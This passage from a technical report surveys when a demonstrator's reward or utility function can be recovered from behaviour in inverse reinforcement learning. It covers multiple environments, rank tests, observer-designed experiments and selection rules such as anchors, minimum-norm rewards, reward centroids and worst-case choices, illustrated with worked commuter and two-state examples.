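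In the commuter's case, the shaped reward still predicts 73% when the connection's reliability drops from 80% to 70%, while the original reward predicts 27%. An observer who watches the commuter under both timetables can therefore rule out one of the two rewards.

The second timetable also reveals something specific about the commuter. Write d for the reward of the direct train, f for the first leg of the other route, and x and y for boarding the second train on time and late. If the observer knows that α = 2 and sees frequencies of 73% and 27%, then

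f + 0.8x + 0.2y − d = 2

f + 0.7x + 0.3y − d = −2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x − y = 40. Missing the connection is as bad for this commuter as 40 extra minutes of travel, which the first timetable alone could not have shown.

A third timetable would add no information, because the advantage of changing trains is linear in the probability of catching the connection, and two points determine a line. The observer still can't tell how much the commuter dislikes the first leg, but can predict how often the commuter will change trains at any such probability. If it were one half, for instance, the commuter would change trains on fewer than 1% of mornings.

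Cao and colleagues prove a general result for soft-optimal demonstrators. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward function but face different discount factors or transition probabilities, and the observer knows both policies exactly. Any reward that explains both policies can differ from the true reward only by a term that counts as shaping in both environments. If constants are the only such terms, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

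The two-state example shows how this works with discount factors. The demonstrator with γ = 0.5 determined two combinations of the four rewards. A second demonstrator with the same reward and γ = 0.75 determines two more:

- r₂ + 3r₃ − 4r₁ = 3
- 4r₃ − 3r₁ − r₄ = 4

Together with the earlier equations, these leave only rewards of the form (c, c, 1 + c, c), which are the true reward plus a constant c. They rule out (0, 1, 0, −2), for example, which fits the first demonstrator perfectly but predicts that the second switches out of A 49% of the time and stays in B 72% of the time, when the true figures are 63% and 83%.

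The result assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly, and errors in estimating them can produce much larger errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this depends on how well conditioned the equations are, that is, on how different the two environments are. With 100 mornings observed under each timetable, the commuter's figure of 40 minutes has a standard error of about 6 minutes. If the reliability had dropped only from 80% to 79%, the standard error would be about 60 minutes, and the observer could not be sure that the commuter minds missing the connection at all.

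Two people with the same reward and different, exactly known discount factors are also hard to find. Observing one person who faces a deadline is sometimes enough. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a finite horizon can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same at every step, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. The future matters less near the deadline, which lets the observer separate immediate rewards from later ones.

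Suppose the two-state demonstrator's run ends after a known number of steps, with no final reward. At the last step only immediate rewards count, so the choices reveal r₂ − r₁ and r₃ − r₄. The choices one step earlier also reveal how much better it is to be in B than in A, which gives r₃ − r₁. The demonstrator switches out of A 50% of the time at the last step and 58% of the time one step earlier. Under (0, 1, 0, −2), it would switch out of A 73% of the time at the last step. But if the reward could change from step to step, the ambiguity would return.

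### Testing whether several demonstrators are enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. The unknowns are the two demonstrators' value functions, which are 2S numbers if there are S states. For each action a, the analyst writes the block

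( I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ )

where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities of action a in the two environments. Stacking the blocks for all actions gives one matrix. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1. The missing one corresponds to the constant, which no behaviour can reveal. More demonstrators add more blocks.

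The test is simpler when the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. It then requires that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The commuter's problem fails this test because the commuter has a real choice only at home.

Small artificial problems usually pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also passed, both with two levels of randomness in the movements and with two discount factors. When the analyst has only estimated the transition probabilities, though, the rank can be misleading because small errors easily change it. For this case, they give a safety margin that the estimated matrix must exceed.

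Their negative result concerns exogenous variables, which evolve independently of what the agent does. If the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward, even up to a constant. Suppose the commuter enjoys sunny mornings, whichever train they take. Within any environment, a bonus for sunshine raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so it never affects a choice. This gap is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather the commuter gets, but it would matter to someone deciding whether the commuter should move to a sunnier town.

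Exogenous variables are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues test a model with 400 states in which a firm chooses its investment while its productivity fluctuates. Identification would need a rank of 799, but two demonstrators give only 552.

Prediction can succeed even when the reward is not identified. If observing a demonstrator in a third environment would add no information to the first two, every reward consistent with the first two gives an optimal policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank test by applying the whole-set test to one new environment. The firm passes it for a third environment in which productivity is much more volatile. In a grid world with random wind, four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

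Knowing the form of the reward can also resolve the ambiguity in it. If the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its remaining capital and its investment, two demonstrators determine the three weights exactly, but the analyst has to know that these are the right three quantities.

### Experiments chosen by the observer

A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals only inequalities, so two environments are rarely enough. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They consider rewards attached to states, and show that two rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. (A reward that is equal everywhere always remains possible, and they set it aside.)

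If the observer can make any action lead anywhere, the following procedure finds the reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, which state to remain in. The preferred states go into the next round, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state.
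3. Adjust the odds in each state by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent.

The second and third steps use the standard gamble again, with actions replacing answers to questions. Each experiment includes a separate gamble for every state, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

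Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. An experimenter can put walls in a mouse's maze but can't make a step to the left carry the mouse to the opposite corner. When only some environments are available, they propose choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards. This eliminates nearly as much as the best possible strategy, with only slightly more experiments, but it can't rule out rewards that would remain after testing every available environment.

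The observer can also keep the environment fixed and vary a known task reward added to the person's unknown one, as Amin, Jiang and Singh do in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In each state the person either remains or moves to a reference state worth zero, and the task reward at which they switch reveals the state's value. Because the task reward has known units, this also determines the scale.

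When someone else sets the tasks, the assistant is no longer guaranteed to identify the person's utility function, since the same task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues instead limit how often the assistant acts badly enough to need correction. With d unknown numbers, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes. If the tasks never change, the assistant learns little about the person but can copy the first demonstration.

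Proposition 4.5 in Lazzati and Metelli's work on utility learning is the corresponding result for utility functions. It applies to problems with at least three states, two actions and two steps. If the observer knows every deterministic optimal policy for every possible starting state, set of transition probabilities and reward function, only one utility function is consistent with those policies.

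A simplified example shows why so much data is enough. In a series of standard gambles, each probability of the largest return is a separate environment, and with ten well-chosen probabilities the observer can locate the utility of a sure return to within a thousandth of the scale. The observer then has to repeat the process for the next return. In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the first action pays the same reward whether the gamble succeeds or fails, so no single gamble covers the whole scale and the observer has to link several smaller gambles.

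The proposition requires infinitely many flawless choices, all made with the same attitude to risk. It shows that the utility function can, in principle, be fully recovered. It doesn't establish how many environments are enough for a useful estimate, and the 15 lab members each supplied one.

### Anchors and smallest rewards

If no more data are available, the analyst can still keep the result from depending on the starting point by using an explicit rule to choose one utility function. If the rule has a unique answer, anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same function, but that function may still be wrong.

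One such rule is the econometricians' practice of fixing the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption. For the anchor action a₀, the formula for consistent rewards becomes

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − α log π(a₀|s) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a₀]

This gives one equation and one unknown per state, and the system has a unique solution when γ is below one. The remaining rewards follow from v.

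The two-state example shows how much depends on the anchor. The following results are worked out here from the two equations that the behaviour determines, r₂ + r₃ − 2r₁ = 1 and 2r₃ − r₁ − r₄ = 2:

- Setting both rewards for switching to zero leaves r₃ − 2r₁ = 1 and 2r₃ − r₁ = 2. The solution is (0, 0, 1, 0), the true reward.
- Setting both rewards for staying to zero leaves r₂ = 1 and r₄ = −2. The solution is (0, 1, 0, −2).

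Both rewards imply the same behaviour in the original environment. The first describes an agent that likes being in B, while the second describes one that likes moving to B, dislikes leaving it and doesn't care about being there. If the switch in A breaks, as in the earlier example, an agent that maximises the second reward keeps pressing it for one point per press and never reaches B.

Each anchor gives a consistent answer, but the demonstrations don't favour either one. An analyst who knows that switching carries no penalty has a reason to choose the first anchor. But zero is often only a convention, and a different one would have given a different account of the agent.

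Other rules choose the smallest reward consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues measure size by the average squared reward, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state and action in the long run. Exactly one consistent reward minimises this average. They state that the rule selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

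Their rule does have a statistical advantage because it gives the estimate a single target, so they can prove how fast the error shrinks as the record of behaviour gets longer. The projection that removes shaping doesn't amplify errors in the estimated policy, and the reward can't drift in a shaping direction as it did with moment matching.

Sparsity rules select simple rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that may change over time and look for one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as some constant reward fits the behaviour, then starting a new one. It provably finds the smallest number of changes, but several rewards can have that number, in which case the algorithm picks one of them. They also propose a rule that minimises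 the number of features, and solve that problem approximately.

The table applies several rules to the two-state example, including two averages explained below. These numbers are also this report's own calculations. The last column gives the preference for switching when both actions in A lead to the same state, a case in which the true preference is zero.

| Rule | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B | Preference for switching in A |
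|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is worth zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying is worth zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Fewest nonzero rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same, weighted by visits | −0.45 | −0.26 | 0.36 | −0.83 | 0.19 |
| Average over a cube | −0.26 | −0.17 | 0.64 | −0.46 | 0.10 |
| Reward centroid | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 | 0.35 |

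Plain gradient ascent starting from zero also produces the fourth row, so this common default is in effect a smallest-norm rule. The sparsity rule recovers the true reward only because that reward has a single nonzero entry. If the true reward had been (0, 1, 0, −2), the rule would still have returned (0, 0, 1, 0).

### Priors, averages and worst cases

A Bayesian analyst gives every candidate utility function a prior probability, removes those that don't fit the data, and reports the probabilities of the rest. This shows the uncertainty that reporting a single function would hide. But where the data don't distinguish between candidates, their relative probabilities come only from the prior.

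The two-lottery problem is an extreme case. If all pairs of U(1) and U(1.5) that satisfy 0 < U(1) < U(1.5) < 2 are equally likely at first, the probability that the demonstrator prefers a coin flip between 0 and 2 to a sure 1 is 75% both before and after the observed choice. If instead U(1) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and U(1.5) anywhere between U(1) and 2, the probability is 50% both before and after. Under either prior, a third of the possible values of U(1.5) fit the choice whatever U(1) is, so the choice gives no information about U(1).

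A common prior over reward functions limits each reward to between −1 and 1 and treats all combinations of rewards as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that this prior can favour some policies over others before anyone has observed any behaviour.

In a small example, an agent in state A can stay, for reward r₁, or move to B, for reward r₂. Once in B, it remains there for good and can choose between two actions, with rewards r₃ and r₄. With γ = 0.5, remaining in A is worth 2r₁, and moving is worth r₂ + max(r₃, r₄). Moving is better for 58% of the rewards in the cube, because the agent can keep taking the better action in B, and the larger of two random rewards averages ⅓. A prior that looks neutral about rewards therefore assigns a higher probability to the agent moving to B than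 to it staying in A.

Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a set of rewards whose implied values and advantages are limited, and choose the limits so that every policy of interest gets an equal volume. They average the consistent rewards in this set to get the reward centroid. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy optimal for the average reward also has the smallest average loss.

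For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid is, up to scale and a constant,

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

Every consistent reward is α log π(a|s) plus a shaping term that depends on the value function v. Whenever v is allowed, so is −v, so the shaping terms average to zero. The centroid is therefore the same short-sighted reward that Cao and colleagues' theorem gives for v = 0. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, it gives one point for the demonstrated action in each visited state and none for any other action, so it only restates the behaviour.

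The simulations fit this reading. Lazzati and Metelli used two 10-by-10 grids, the second of which had arrow actions that moved the agent in the opposite direction. They planned with the centroid in the second grid and compared the result with a policy that copies the demonstrator's occupancies as closely as possible. The two policies were very similar because both tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. The main difference was that the centroid treats all visited states alike, while the copying policy gives more weight to states the demonstrator visited often.

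These comparisons show how the rule behaves, but not whether a demonstrator with a particular goal would approve of it. For example, someone who wanted to reach a certain square would not want an assistant to press the same arrows after their directions had changed. The set is also balanced only for the original environment, and may not be balanced in a new one. The centroid seems a reasonable guide to action when there is no other information, but a poor description of what the demonstrator wants.

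A more cautious rule, proposed by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, is to choose whatever minimises the largest possible loss over the feasible set, and to report that loss. If that loss is too large, the data aren't good enough for the purpose. When the output is a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set, because a compromise between rewards that fit the data may not fit the data.

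Suppose someone has to act once for the two-state demonstrator in A, where both actions now lead to the same state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true preference for switching could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.67. Switching with a probability of 57% limits the expected loss to 0.29. If rewards may lie between −2 and 2, the best probability is 50% and the limit is 0.67. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the analyst's bound. Without a bound, the worst-case loss would be infinite.

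### When a starting utility is a reasonable rule

Another possible rule is to change a starting utility only as far as the behaviour requires. TRACTOR-UL does this if it runs with small steps until it fits the behaviour and a single constraint is active. It then returns the consistent utility nearest to the start, which is also the most probable consistent utility under a Gaussian prior centred on the start, with equal and independent uncertainty at every grid point.

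Such a rule is easy to defend when the starting point contains information about the person and the analyst chose it before looking at the results. Participant 10's answers to the standard gambles, which already fitted the game well, are a good example. A linear utility is a weaker choice if the only reason for using it is simplicity, although it could be reasonable for small stakes, where people have less reason to be averse to risk.

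The algorithm also has to preserve the information in the starting utility, which TRACTOR-UL may not do if the steps are large or there are several constraints. An analyst who wants the nearest consistent utility can find it directly by minimising the distance to the starting utility, subject to a limit on non-compatibility. On a grid, this is a standard convex problem with a single solution, which does not depend on the step size.

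The choice of distance still matters. If the analyst is sure about the utility of small returns and unsure about large ones, the distance should give more weight to changes at small returns. The equal weights in TRACTOR-UL are as much a part of the prior guess as the starting curve.

To let readers repeat the calculation, a report on the learned utility should therefore give the starting utility and where it came from, the measure of distance, the limits on the search set, and the non-compatibility before and after learning. If the analyst used an iterative algorithm, the report should also give the step size, the number of iterations and any averaging.

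To judge the result, readers also need to know which utilities the data changed and how far each could vary without worsening the fit. In the two-lottery problem, starting from a linear utility function gives a learned U(1) of 1.077. Anyone reporting that figure should add that U(1) started at 1 and that any value between 0 and 2 would have fitted the demonstrator's choice equally well.
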